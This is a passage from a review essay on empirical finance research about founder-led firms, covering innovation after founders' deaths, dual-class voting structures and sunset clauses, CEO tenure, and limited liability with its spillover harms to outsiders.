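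With the instruments, the estimated effects became much larger.

| Method | Extra research spending (points of assets) | Extra capital spending (points of assets) |
|---|---|---|
| Founder against successor in the same firm | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Instruments, in a model designed for yes-or-no variables | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Instruments, in the standard model | 5.4 | 15.5 |

(The 1.1 in the first row is the figure from Fahlenbrach's regression table; his text gives 1.2.)

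The bottom row is hard to believe because it would mean that founders double a typical firm's research spending and more than triple its capital spending. In the raw data, founder-led firms spent about 7% of their assets on capital investment and other firms about 6%. If the true effect were 15.5 points, this simple comparison would have to miss almost all of it.

The founding date is probably part of the problem, since a company from the 1920s may invest less than a younger rival whoever runs it. Fahlenbrach controls for firm age when he studies firm value, but not when he studies research and capital spending, so the instrumental-variable estimates of the founder effect on spending may include the effect of a firm being young. The within-firm estimates are more credible but may also be somewhat too high.

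Founders also made more frequent but smaller acquisitions than other chief executives, and about 61% of their acquisitions were in the firm's own industry, compared with 53% for the others. An owner who wanted to reduce their own risk would have a reason to buy unrelated businesses, whose profits might hold up when the main business did badly.

Fahlenbrach found that an investor who bought equal amounts of every founder-led firm in the sample each July from 1993, and held them until the end of 2002, would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard benchmark. The benchmark allows for market movements and for the tendency of some kinds of share, such as those of small companies, to earn more. The excess return was 5.8% when he left out technology firms, and 4.4% when he controlled for industry, size, the chief executive's tenure and stake, and many other characteristics.

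These returns are puzzling because anyone can look up whether a founder runs a company. If investors had known that founders were better, they would have paid more for the shares and then earned ordinary returns. Fahlenbrach found that founder-led firms did not keep surprising investors with good profits. Allowing for the firms' heavier investment reduced the excess return by only about 0.6 percentage points a year.

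The returns could also be partly luck. The margin of error around 4.4% runs from roughly 0.4% to 8.4%, and most of the decade was a boom, when firms that had invested heavily were likely to do well. Fahlenbrach himself asks whether the result would hold in periods with more recessions. High returns in these years are therefore weak evidence that founders make better decisions and a poor measure of how much danger the firms were in.

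### Innovation after a founder dies

Research spending measures what a firm puts into innovation, and patents are the usual measure of what it produces. In *Are Founder CEOs Effective Innovators?*, Kim and Koo (2018) used patent citations at S&P 1500 firms between 1994 and 2008 to argue that founders promote innovation. But founders may simply stay at firms that are about to invent something, so two later studies looked at founders who died or left because of illness.

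*Founder CEOs and innovation* (Lee, Kim and Bae, 2020) studied US listed firms whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. It counted each firm's patents, weighting each patent by the number of later patents that cite it, a common measure of importance. The weighted count fell by 43.8% when a hired executive replaced a founder, even after controlling for research spending. Inventors also left after the change.

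They found that firms run by founders produced more of the most and least valuable patents, and more patents that explored new areas. This suggests that founders backed projects with less certain results. Yet Lee, Kim and Bae found no evidence that founders spent more on research. If so, two firms with equal research budgets can take very different risks, which a study of spending alone would miss.

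Fitzgerald (2022), in *'Til death do us part*, found a much smaller loss of innovation. He identified 212 US listed firms whose founder-CEO died or had to step down through illness between 1981 and 2011. He paired each with a firm of similar size in the same industry whose founder stayed, and estimated the effect as:

(change at the firm that lost its founder) − (change at the firm that kept its founder)

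Before the founders left, the two groups of firms were similar in patents, acquisitions, debt and research spending. Afterwards, the firms that lost their founder produced about 10% fewer patents than the others. Most of the fall came three or more years after the departure, as expected if research takes time to produce patents. Citations per patent didn't change noticeably.

| | Lee, Kim and Bae | Fitzgerald |
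|---|---|---|
| Founder departures | Sudden deaths, 1979–2002 | 212 deaths and illnesses, 1981–2011 |
| Main measure | Patents weighted by citations | Number of patents |
| Fall after a founder's departure | 43.8% | About 10% |
| Quality of patents | More of the best and the worst under founders | No clear difference on average |
| Research spending | No evidence of a difference | No clear difference |

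A small part of the gap comes from how Fitzgerald measures patents. His 10% is a fall in one plus the number of patents, because he takes logarithms and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The average before the founder's departure corresponds to about 1.8 patents a year. For a firm at that level, a 10% fall in his measure means a fall of about 15% in patents themselves.

Weighting by citations can make a larger difference. A firm with 20 patents, 18 cited once each and two cited 20 times each, has 58 citations. Without the two most-cited patents, its patent count would be 10% lower, but its citations would fall to 18, or by 69%. However, its citations per patent would also fall sharply, and Fitzgerald found no such fall. His average gives each firm equal weight, so it could hide losses at a few firms with many patents, but weighting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

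Another difference is that Fitzgerald included illnesses. An illness gives the board time to prepare a successor, which should reduce the harm from the founder's departure, but the founder may already have been working less before leaving. In their working paper *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, revised May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth examined 449 deaths of US chief executives and concluded that researchers should analyse sudden and foreseeable deaths separately. When they knew the start date of an illness, it typically lasted between four and five months. A few months' warning might help a firm keep its inventors, but it seems too short to explain most of a gap that developed over several years.

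Sudden deaths of founders are also rare, which makes estimates from them imprecise. Jenter and colleagues found 152 sudden deaths over 33 years, and founders made up 40% of their whole sample. If the proportion was similar among the sudden deaths, only about 60 were founders. With so few cases, an estimated effect usually has to be large to be statistically significant, so published estimates tend to overstate the effect.

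Fitzgerald's estimate is also biased, probably in founders' favor, because he chose comparison firms whose founders stayed for at least three more years. This excludes founders who lost their jobs in that time, perhaps because they had done badly. Requiring two or five years instead gave similar results, but any such rule leaves out some failures. Together, the studies support the conclusion that firms patent less after losing a founder, and Fitzgerald's smaller figure is the safer estimate of the decline.

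Fitzgerald's estimate shows no clear change in research spending, but it is too imprecise to contradict Fahlenbrach. Research spending fell by 1 percentage point of assets relative to the comparison firms, close to the difference Fahlenbrach found between founders and successors, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Founders may well spend more on research, with this sample too small or too varied to show it.

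Successors made up for some of the lost innovation by buying it. They were 50% more likely than founders to acquire another company in a given year, and their firms obtained about 9% more patents from outside. On average, the buyer's share price rose by 2.1% around acquisitions by successors but fell by 0.3% around those by founders. Fahlenbrach had found that founders bought more companies, but he compared them with chief executives at other firms. A successor at a founder's firm may have a particular need to buy technology because the firm's own research is producing less.

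Successors also raised debt relative to assets by about 12% and had about one more senior executive than the typical founder, who had five. Founder-led firms were almost twice as likely to lose a senior executive in a given year.

Fitzgerald found no significant difference in profitability or market valuation between the firms that lost their founder and those that kept theirs. He concludes that the successors' better acquisitions, greater borrowing and larger teams made up for the lost inventions. That may be right, but he could not measure the value of each change separately, and the lost patents may have been worth too little to affect the value of the whole firm.

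### Equal averages and different extremes

An average will hide founders' influence if some do better than other executives and others do worse. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) argued that chief executives can only change a firm's results if they control its important decisions, so firms with powerful chief executives should have more variable results. They measured power by the chief executive's formal titles and by whether he or she was a founder or the only insider on the board. As they expected, share returns varied more at firms with powerful chief executives.

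A simple model shows how this can happen without changing the average. Let *p* be the weight of the chief executive's own judgement in the firm's decisions, from 0 to 1. Let *c* be the spread (standard deviation) in results that chief executives would cause if each decided alone, and let *e* be the spread from everything else. If the two are unrelated, then:

spread of results = √(*p*²*c*² + *e*²)

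Suppose *c* is 40 points and *e* is 30. If the chief executive decides alone, *p* is 1 and the spread is 50 points. If colleagues and directors reduce *p* to 0.6, the spread falls to 38.4 points. The average stays the same because they restrain good ideas as much as bad ones.

Those numbers are close to the share-price volatility in Fahlenbrach's sample, which averaged 49.8% a year at founder-led firms and 38.4% at the rest. If two firms had these volatilities and the same average return of 10% a year, and their returns followed a bell curve, their chances of a bad year would be as follows.

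| Return in one year | Firm with 38.4% volatility | Firm with 49.8% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 20% or more | 22% | 27% |
| Loss of 50% or more | 6% | 11% |
| Loss of 80% or more | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The second firm's volatility is only 30% higher, but it is nearly four times as likely to lose 80% of its value. It is also nearly four times as likely to return 100% or more, so an investor who holds many such firms may not mind. Real share prices don't follow a bell curve closely, especially at the extremes, so the ratios matter more than the exact percentages.

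Some of the gap in volatility has causes other than having a founder in charge. Founder-led firms in the sample were less than half as old as the others on average and had about a quarter of the assets, and young, small companies tend to have volatile share prices whoever runs them. In the first essay of *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, Nishikawa (2020) tried to separate these influences by comparing founder-led and other S&P 1500 firms between 2001 and 2014, with controls for characteristics of the firm and the chief executive. One of the controls is how much the executive's pay would rise with volatility, since options are worth more when a share price swings widely.

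Founder-led firms had higher operating risk but lower financial risk. Their overall risk was still higher, so their safer finances did not fully offset the riskier business. The pattern also held when Nishikawa matched each founder-led firm with a similar firm under a hired executive. An undiversified owner has reason to avoid debt, and volatile profits give a founder even more reason to keep the firm's finances safe.

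Other evidence on debt mostly agrees. Fitzgerald's finding that borrowing rose after founders left suggests that the founders had kept it low. In Fahlenbrach's sample, founder-led firms also had less long-term debt, but the difference disappeared once he controlled for firm size.

Nishikawa also found that whether the founder chaired the board helped explain overall and financial risk, while a large ownership stake did not. This fits an explanation based on power better than one based on wealth. But the Chinese survey found a weaker link between founders and risk when the chief executive chaired the board, so the evidence on this point conflicts. The two studies cover different countries and measure risk differently, and chairing the board may add less power for a founder who already dominates the firm.

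Volatility captures only part of what Adams and colleagues had in mind. A powerful founder who is consistently excellent or consistently poor makes the firm's results better or worse without making them vary more from year to year. To detect this, researchers have to compare founders with their successors.

Jenter and colleagues studied share prices around the sudden deaths of chief executives. Over the four days around a death, prices fell by about 1% on average, whether or not the chief executive was a founder. But they fell by 5.9% when the founder was under 59 and rose by 7.0% when the founder was over 65. Investors seem to have regretted losing the younger founders and welcomed the departure of many older ones. This helps explain why studies that average over all founders, such as the 1985 study in which prices tended to rise, reveal little about any particular founder. Each age group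 contains few people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Changes in profitability, profit margins and overheads over the following two years also varied more after founders' deaths than after hired executives' deaths. Some of the founders' firms improved greatly and others declined greatly, with an average change close to zero. If founders had little influence, or if they were all about as good as their successors, their deaths should not have had such different effects. Some of the variation may come from the successors, but hired executives' successors vary in quality too, so the extra variation after founders' deaths probably reflects the founders.

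The share-price reactions were not significantly more spread out for founders than for others. So the evidence that founders widen the range of results is stronger for profits over two years than for what investors expected in the first few days.

### Research in family firms

Family firms in general don't share the founders' large research budgets. *Doing More with Less* (Duran et al., 2016) found that family firms spend less on research than other firms but get more innovation from each dollar. The studies of founders' deaths suggest that founders also get high output from a given budget, so founders and families seem to differ mainly in how much they are willing to spend. A family that has most of its wealth in the firm may approve fewer projects and watch them more closely.

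This restraint depends on how the firm is doing. Chrisman and Patel (2012), in *Variations in R&D Investments of Family and Nonfamily Firms*, found that family firms spend more on research when their performance disappoints. A family that values control has reason to do this because a long decline could force it to sell. Like the Spanish mill owners who stayed out of cooperatives, it may accept more risk when caution would endanger its control. A hired executive under pressure to restore profits might instead cut research to lower costs immediately.

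Many samples of family firms include some that a founder still runs, so the gap in research spending between founders and heirs is probably wider than in these comparisons.

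## Voting control that exceeds ownership

A founder with 20% of a firm's shares and 71% of its votes, as in the earlier dual-class example, is safe from dismissal but bears only a fifth of any loss. Some economists argue that this security lets founders finish long projects that outside shareholders would misjudge and stop. Others argue that it lets founders spend the firm's money on themselves while other shareholders pay most of the cost. Both can be true of the same firm at different times, and much of the recent evidence suggests that the balance between them shifts as a firm ages.

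### Protected vision and private benefits

Chemmanur and Jiao's 2012 paper, which Adams and Ferreira review, models how extra voting control can benefit a firm. A founder takes the firm public and later chooses between a project that shows its quality quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. Outside investors know the founder's reputation but not their ability, so they can't tell a slow success from a mistake. If every share has one vote, poor early results may provoke a fight for control, so the founder chooses the quick project to avoid one. High-vote shares remove that threat, but they also protect untalented founders, who can then put in little effort. The model predicts that founders with strong reputations will choose dual-class shares in industries where long projects are most valuable.

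Kim and colleagues give another reason to protect founders. Much of what a founder builds is of little use outside the firm, and once the work is done, shareholders may gain by dismissing the founder. A founder who expects this will put in less effort, which economists call a holdup problem. Secure voting control solves this problem, but it also leaves the founder free to take private benefits later.

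Private benefits are gains from control that other shareholders don't share, such as inflated pay, prestige or a contract for a relative's company. Suppose a controller owns 5% of a firm and can make it buy another of their businesses at too high a price. The deal lowers the firm's value by $100 million and brings the controller $10 million privately. As a shareholder the controller loses $5 million, so they come out $5 million ahead, while the other shareholders lose $95 million. In general, a self-interested controller will approve a harmful project whenever:

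private benefit > ownership share × loss in firm value

| Controller's share of cash flow | Largest loss in firm value the controller would accept for a $10 million private benefit |
|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million |
| 20% | $50 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 100% | $10 million |

In a 2019 law article, Bebchuk and Kastiel warned about controllers with very small stakes. Such controllers need unusual share structures. If public shares carry one vote each, a 5% owner whose shares carry ten votes each has only about 34% of the votes. To guarantee a majority, that owner would need more than 19 votes per share, or public shares with no votes.

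The inequality includes the controller's ownership but not their votes. A hired chief executive with 1% of the shares has an even stronger motive to waste money than a founder with 20%, but shareholders can dismiss the executive. Waste therefore depends on a small stake and a secure position together, which makes it hard for researchers to separate their effects.

### Evidence that controllers waste money

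Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for signs of waste at US dual-class firms. Their largest sample covered 503 firms, where insiders held 67% of the votes and 39% of the cash flow on average. They divided votes by cash-flow rights and compared firms with higher and lower ratios. At firms with higher ratios:

- An extra dollar of the firm's cash was worth less to outside shareholders.
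- Chief executives earned more.
- Investors reacted worse to acquisitions, and managers were less likely to drop a deal that investors disliked.
- Capital spending added less to shareholder value.

These findings support one another, since investors who expect managers to waste money should put a low value on the firm's cash. The relationships were stronger where insiders held more than half the votes, and they also appeared when dual-class firms were compared with similar single-class ones. But Masulis and colleagues did not use an instrumental variable because they thought no credible one existed, so the selection problem remains.

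Adams and Ferreira's objection to composite measures applies here too, since the waste could come from insiders' smaller stakes rather than their extra votes.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined insiders' voting rights and cash-flow rights separately in a panel of dual-class firms from 1995 to 2002. It measured firm value by Tobin's q, which is roughly a firm's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. In ordinary regressions, q was higher where insiders had more cash-flow rights and lower where they had more votes. With instrumental variables, the estimates for votes lost almost all their statistical significance, while those for cash-flow rights generally kept it.

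The most useful firms for this question are the roughly 40% of the panel where insiders held most of the votes but less than half of the cash-flow rights. These insiders were all secure in their control, so differences between the firms come mainly from ownership. Firm value again rose with cash-flow rights, but the result was significant in only three of five instrumental-variable regressions, and the instruments predicted ownership weakly. One instrument was whether the company bore a person's name, which has the problem described earlier.

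On balance, the evidence that small stakes lower a firm's value is stronger than the evidence that extra votes do. This matters for regulation because requiring controllers to keep a minimum stake would directly address the motive for waste, while capping votes per share would do so only if founders responded by keeping more shares.

A lower valuation doesn't necessarily mean that investors lose money, because the price they pay may already reflect the controller's behaviour. Gompers and colleagues found no reliable abnormal returns on dual-class shares, which fits this explanation.

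Anderson and colleagues found in a 2023 working paper that founding families control most dual-class firms. They also found that, between 2001 and 2017, holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled dual-class firms earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class firms without a founding family. They call this a control risk premium, meaning extra return for bearing uncertainty about how a controller will treat outside shareholders. Single-class family firms had a smaller premium and dual-class firms without a controlling family had none, so the premium seems to come more from the family than from the share structure. But as Adams and Ferreira point out, families are not assigned to firms at random, and the returns could instead reflect skill that investors had underestimated.

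### Innovation at dual-class firms

If secure voting control helps founders pursue long-term projects, dual-class firms should be more inventive. *Dual-class share structure and innovation* (Baran, Forst and Via, 2023) compared dual-class firms with single-class firms that had similar takeover defences. Firms where insiders' voting control exceeded their ownership by more produced more patents, both in total and per dollar of research, and their patents were better and more original.

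However, most of the benefit was at firms that were short of money or faced strong competition, and it faded within ten years of listing. It also depended on having innovative insiders, because unequal votes protect whoever holds them, including insiders who are not good at innovating.

Kim and colleagues found a more lasting effect when they compared firms that adopted dual-class shares after listing with firms that kept a single class. The adopters' patents received more citations afterwards, and the gap widened over time. Most of the increase came from firms that began to produce cited patents, and there was less evidence of an increase at firms that already had them. Firms that gave up dual-class shares showed the opposite pattern.

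The two studies may disagree about how long the benefit lasts because they use different comparison groups. Baran and colleagues matched firms on takeover protection, so they measured what unequal votes add to other defences. Kim and colleagues compared adopters with single-class firms in general, so some of the effect they found could come from having any kind of takeover protection. The adopters were also a different group from newly listed firms. Either way, a rise in cited patents doesn't show that the research was worth its cost.

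A third approach looks beyond the firms that chose dual-class shares. *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2022) examines 13 regulatory events in the 1980s that changed whether US listed firms could adopt unequal votes. The New York Stock Exchange moved to allow them, while the American Stock Exchange and the body behind Nasdaq moved to restrict them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, then imposed a one-share, one-vote rule on all exchanges, but a court struck down the rule in 1990.

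Investors mostly welcomed restrictions. On the two exchanges that were tightening their rules, share prices rose by 3.9% on average, after adjusting for risk, when a ban became more likely. In New York they fell by 0.8% when dual-class shares became more likely. The gains from a ban were smaller at firms that did a lot of research. Around the SEC's rule, firms with no research spending gained 0.152% a day, and the gain shrank by 0.040 percentage points for each standard deviation of research spending. It would disappear only at firms whose research spending was almost four standard deviations above zero. This is evidence that investors thought a ban would help research-heavy firms less, but only weak evidence that they thought it would harm them.

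The later results are clearer evidence against a ban. Compared with similar New York firms, firms on the exchanges that restricted dual-class shares cut research spending by 12.5%, and their growth, profitability and valuation also fell.

That effect looks too large to come only from losing the option to adopt dual-class shares. In Kim and colleagues' data, the percentage of US listed firms with such shares rose from about 3% in the early 1980s to about 7% in the early 1990s. If the restrictions had stopped another 8% of firms from adopting them, and those firms had been typical spenders that then gave up research entirely, average research spending would have fallen by only 8%. The New York firms were also an imperfect comparison group, because their own exchange was loosening its rules. Some of the decline probably reflects other differences between the exchanges in that decade, which would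 also explain why investors had welcomed changes that seemed to do so much harm.

### How the effects change with age

In 2024, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 US dual-class firms with single-class firms of similar size, industry and profitability that had listed at about the same time. At the end of the listing year, average Tobin's q was 3.20 at the dual-class firms and 2.81 at the single-class firms, a premium of about 14%. The premium shrank as the firms aged, and from the seventh year the dual-class firms' q was about 0.2 lower.

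Only firms managed by a founder younger than 49 had the initial premium. The later discount was linked to the wedge, which grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years as insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34%. Under the inequality above, that fall would increase the loss to the firm that an insider would accept, from about $23 million to $29 million, in exchange for a $10 million private benefit. The discount in years seven and eight was mostly at firms whose wedge had widened.

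But fashionable firms may get both high valuations and favourable terms for their founders when they list. If the fashion then passes, their valuations will fall whatever their voting structure. Studies of other periods also find different valuations at listing. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter found that firms that listed with dual-class shares in the 1990s traded at a discount from the start. Fewer of those firms were founder-led technology companies, and more were subsidiaries that a parent had partly sold.

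Studying firms that change their share structure after listing avoids the fashion problem. In Kim and colleagues' data, a firm's q rose by 0.21, relative to firms that stayed single-class, in the year it adopted dual-class shares. It stayed higher for about five years, and the gap had disappeared by the tenth. Investors' first reactions fit this pattern. When a firm that had been listed for 12 years or less announced the change, its share price rose by 2.9% relative to the market over seven trading days. For older firms, the reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower, which made it slightly negative.

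A smaller comparison relies on a difference in exchange rules before 1986, when the New York Stock Exchange did not yet allow its firms to adopt unequal voting rights. Across 22 adoptions by firms on the other two exchanges, Tobin's q rose by about 0.28 relative to similar New York firms. With so few cases, this mainly shows that the larger study's result is not specific to its method.

The earlier version of this work, by Kim and Michaely (2019), concluded that profit margins, labour productivity and innovation declined as dual-class firms aged. The 2026 version still finds that valuations decline, but it reverses the conclusion about innovation. A mature dual-class firm may therefore still be inventive while its shareholders receive less of the benefit.

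Two findings suggest how the value is lost. Among firms with weak sales, mature dual-class firms adjusted their capital spending to their investment opportunities less than mature single-class firms did, while young dual-class firms showed no such difference. Controllers of older firms seem reluctant to shrink them. Investors also pay more for votes as firms age. High-vote shares traded at an average premium of about 5%, and for the same firm the premium was 9.6 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter of ages than in the youngest. The higher premium could mean that controllers are taking larger private benefits. Adams and Ferreira suggest another possibility, that each vote becomes more valuable when insiders have sold shares and other shareholders have a better chance of influencing the outcome of a vote.

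The model in Kim and colleagues' paper shows how an early premium can turn into a discount. It assumes that a founder with secure control diverts a growing share of the firm's cash flow:

share diverted in year *t* = *φ*(1 − e^(−*τt*))

Here *φ* is the share the founder eventually takes and *τ* is how quickly they become entrenched. If *φ* is 25% and *τ* is 0.1, the founder diverts about 2% in the first year, 13% in the seventh and 22% in the twentieth. Expecting this income makes the founder work harder at the start, which raises cash flow in every later year. Early on, shareholders gain more from the extra work than they expect to lose to diversion. Later the extra work is done and the diversion is near its peak, so the shares are worth less than those of a similar single-class firm.

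### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is a charter term that ends unequal voting. It can take effect after a fixed number of years, when the controller's ownership falls below a threshold, or when the controller transfers their shares. Some proposals tie the clause to the founder's age or let low-vote shareholders decide at regular intervals whether to keep unequal voting. A sunset clause seems an obvious remedy if the advantages of dual-class shares fade after several years.

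Most existing sunset clauses let the controller decide when the dual-class structure ends. In Kim and Michaely's data, two-thirds of dual-class firms had a sunset clause, but most of the clauses depended on transfers or ownership, so a controller who keeps enough shares never triggers them. Only 15% of the firms that listed with dual-class shares between 1994 and 2015 had moved to a single class by the end of the study. Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov found in 2022 that founder-controlled firms were substantially less likely than other dual-class firms to adopt time or ownership clauses.

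Bebchuk and Kastiel argue for clauses that expire after a fixed time, and Cremers and colleagues suggest at least seven years, based on when the discount appears. Kim and colleagues object that a founder who expects to lose control will invest less in the firm from the start.

The table uses their model to compare the two positions. It keeps the figures from the last example and assumes that the founder retains 20% of the shares, values each diverted dollar at 50 cents, and applies a discount rate 5 points above the firm's growth rate. It shows how much more or less the shares would be worth than those of a single-class firm under the same founder.

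| Years after listing | Permanent unequal votes | Seven-year sunset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.2% | +0.9% |
| 5 | +0.1% | +1.8% |
| 10 | −2.4% | +2.9% |
| 20 | −4.8% | +2.9% |

With permanent control, the founder puts in 25% more effort than with a single class of shares. With a sunset clause that ends control after seven years, the increase is only 3%, because most of the private benefits would have come later. Investors who buy at listing are better off with permanent control, since the price they pay reflects all future years. By the tenth year, shareholders would be better off if the firm had started with a sunset clause. This helps explain why investors might accept permanent control at listing and complain about it later.

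The example depends heavily on the assumption that founders work harder because they expect to divert money. A founder who works for the value of their shares, or for their reputation, would lose much less motivation under a sunset clause, so the clause would cost investors little.

Kim and colleagues infer that sunset clauses weaken founders' incentives even before a firm moves to a single share class. One piece of their evidence is that valuations fell at first when firms without a clause made the move, but did not noticeably change at firms with one. It is just as plausible that investors in the firms with a clause had expected the change and already priced it in. This comparison is also of little use for judging a fixed limit of seven or ten years, since most clauses depend on transfers or ownership.

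Belgium provides rare evidence of what happens when the law ends unequal voting at every firm. In the 1930s, its stock exchange marked dual-class firms with asterisks to shame them, and parliament abolished unequal voting in 1934. At firms that had adopted unequal votes late, Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof found that shareholders reacted badly to the asterisks and well to abolition. At firms founded with unequal votes, the asterisks had no effect and shareholders reacted slightly negatively to abolition. This resembles the pattern by firm age in the United States, although late adopters are not always old firms.

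### Conflicting results on risk

Excess voting control could make a firm either bolder or more cautious. A controller who bears little of any loss may back a reckless favourite project, while one who draws steady private benefits from the firm has a reason to avoid anything that might end them. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, partly because they measured different things.

Hong, Kim and Welker (2017), in *Divergence of Cash Flow and Voting Rights, Opacity, and Stock Price Crash*, studied dual-class firms in 20 countries between 1995 and 2007. They used three measures of crash risk, based on weekly share returns after removing general market movements:

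- whether a firm's returns included a few very large falls
- how volatile its returns were in bad weeks compared with good weeks
- how likely it was to have an extremely bad week in a given year

Among firms that disclosed little, those with a larger wedge had more crashes. The relationship was weaker where outsiders monitored firms more effectively. The researchers explain this with an earlier theory in which insiders hide bad news to conceal what they have taken, and the bad news comes out all at once when there is too much to hide.

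In *Multiple Large Shareholders and Corporate Risk-taking*, Boubaker, Rouatbi and Nguyen found that firms' profits, valuations and share returns differed less from a statistical model's predictions where control exceeded ownership by more. They studied 525 French listed firms between 2003 and 2007. Many French owners gain extra votes through pyramids, in which they control one company that controls another. In one of the paper's examples, a family holds 50% of the cash-flow rights and 70% of the votes in company A, which holds 60% of both in company B. The family also directly holds 5% of B's cash-flow rights and 10% of its votes.

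- Cash-flow rights in B: 50% × 60% + 5% = 35%.
- Voting rights in B: 60% (the weaker of the two links in the chain) + 10% = 70%.
- Wedge: 70 − 35 = 35 percentage points.

The researchers divide this wedge by the voting rights, which gives an excess control of 50% in the example. The average in their sample was about 21%. They also found that profits were more volatile in firms with a second large shareholder, presumably because that shareholder could stop the controller from avoiding risk. The standard deviation of return on assets was 6.8 points in these firms, against 4.9 in firms with only one large shareholder.

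*Incentives vs. Control* (2004), an early version of Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's work on dual-class firms, linked greater voting control to underinvestment and greater cash-flow rights to bolder strategies.

| Study | Measure | Firms with more excess control |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Sudden falls in the share price | More crashes if they disclosed little |
| Boubaker and colleagues | Unexpected swings in profit, valuation and share returns | Smaller swings |
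| Gompers and colleagues | Sales growth, capital spending, and research and advertising | Less of each where insiders had more votes, more where they had more cash-flow rights |
| Baran and colleagues | Patents and the chief executive's willingness to innovate | More innovation, mostly in the first ten years |

The results on crashes and volatility can both be right, because a firm that hides bad news looks steady until it can't hide any more. Suppose a firm's true profits over five years are $8 million, $6 million, $5 million, $4 million and $2 million. If its managers report $8 million in each of the first four years, they overstate profits by a total of $9 million and must report a loss of $7 million in the fifth. A study of the first four years would record no volatility. The French sample ended in 2007, and the researchers chose those years because they were calm, so crashes would have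 been less likely to appear.

The French result may also reflect wealth more than votes. Boubaker and colleagues argue that families with a large wedge often lack the money to buy more shares. Such a family would be cautious for the same reasons as any undiversified owner. The American recapitalisations described earlier fit this reading, since risk rose after insiders sold shares but kept control. A founder with high-vote shares and billions in other assets may behave differently from a French family that controls a firm through a pyramid.

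### How long chief executives last

The evidence that unequal votes keep chief executives in their jobs is mixed, though both sides of the dual-class debate usually assume they do. Smart and colleagues found some evidence of this among firms that listed in the 1990s, where chief executive turnover was slightly less frequent and depended less on profits at dual-class firms than at single-class ones. There is little difference in more recent data.

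In 2025, Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared each of 79 venture-backed dual-class firms with two similar single-class firms. After listing, the median chief executive lasted 5.6 years at the dual-class firms and 4.4 years at the single-class firms. The gap came from takeovers, since 32% of the single-class firms were bought, compared with 16% of the dual-class firms. In a given year, the chance that a chief executive resigned or the board replaced them was 7.0% at dual-class firms and 7.6% at single-class firms. Poor performance accounted for an estimated 66% of departures at dual-class firms and 59% at single-class firms, but that difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample this size.

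Adams and Ferreira reached a similar result with 466 dual-class and 2,046 single-class firms. They estimated how many years a chief executive would serve in the first ten years after the firm listed, using a method that allows for those still in office when the data ended.

| Chief executive at listing | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.24 years | 6.53 years |
| Founders | 7.25 years | 7.12 years |
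| Hired executives | 5.38 years | 6.14 years |

The difference for founders is about seven weeks, with a margin of error from six months less to nine months more. Founders as a group lasted 1.1 years longer than hired executives, so the data were good enough to detect a difference of that size.

The evidence is less clear over longer periods. When Adams and Ferreira excluded firms that listed after 2015, founders at dual-class firms had served an average of 8.3 years, compared with 6.1 years at single-class firms. That comparison includes only 61 founders of dual-class firms. In the full sample, just 21 founders, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, were known to be in office 11 or more years after a dual-class listing. With so few cases, an effect of unequal votes on very long tenures could easily go undetected.

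Dual-class shares may make some changes of control easier. In a 2015 model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, a founder and an outsider each have private knowledge of how well they could run the firm. With one class of shares, the outsider has to buy a large part of the founder's stake to gain control. The founder knows more about what the stake is worth and may hold out for too high a price, so the sale can fail even when the outsider would run the firm better. If voting rights are separate from cash-flow rights, the founder can hand over control, keep most of the stake and profit from the outsider's better management. This works best when the founder cares mainly about money, because a founder who values control for its own sake may refuse any reasonable offer.

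None of this shows that anyone can remove an unwilling controller who holds most of the votes. Such a controller could vote out directors who tried. The recorded departures include people who chose to leave, and founders can give up the chief executive's job while keeping the votes that decide who sits on the board. In a 2022 study of US listings, Field and Lowry found that the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of dual-class firms, so averages across all these firms are weak evidence about the minority whose chief executive holds a majority. Aran and colleagues found that turnover was unrelated to the chief executive's voting power, but their sample of 79 dual-class firms included few chief executives with a majority.

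## Harm that falls on outsiders: limited liability and the controlling owner

A failed product and a chemical spill can cost a firm's shareholders the same amount, but the spill may also poison a town. The usual measures of risk count only the shareholders' loss, so they are a poor guide to outside harm, which is loss to people who are neither owners nor customers of the firm (a negative externality).

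Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the firm causes. This lets people buy shares in hundreds of companies without investigating each one, which makes it easier for firms to raise money. But once a firm owes its victims more than its assets are worth, its shareholders lose nothing further if the harm grows.

### A project that pays its owners and costs society

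Suppose a firm worth 200 can start a project that has a 95% chance of earning 100 and a 5% chance of causing 3,000 in harm. If the harm occurs, the victims sue and recover only 200, which is everything the firm has.

- Owners: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = +85
- Outsiders: −0.05 × 2,800 = −140
- Society: 85 − 140 = −55

If the shareholders had to pay the full 3,000, they would expect to lose 55 and would refuse the project. Limited liability turns that loss into an expected gain of 85.

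Every shareholder expects to gain, however the shares are divided. A founder with 20% of the shares expects to gain 17, and the other shareholders expect to gain 68 between them. Giving the founder ten votes per share changes who makes the decision but not what anyone expects to gain from it. A widely held firm whose executives serve its shareholders would go ahead too.

### Fear of ruin, other holdings and conscience

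A founder may mind losing the firm more than its market value suggests, because most of their wealth is in it (the reason for caution in the mean-variance formula) or because they value control. But in this example, a sole owner would refuse the project only if losing the firm felt like a loss of more than 1,900, or nine and a half times its market value.

Fear of ruin is more likely to affect precautions. Suppose the owners could spend 20 on a safety measure that cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. Owners who care only about market value would turn it down, because it would be worth only 12 to them: 8 in lower expected losses and 4 in higher expected earnings. It would be worth 28 to a founder who felt losing the firm as a loss of 600, so that founder would buy it. It would be worth 124 to society, enough to turn the whole project from a loss of 55 into a gain of 49.

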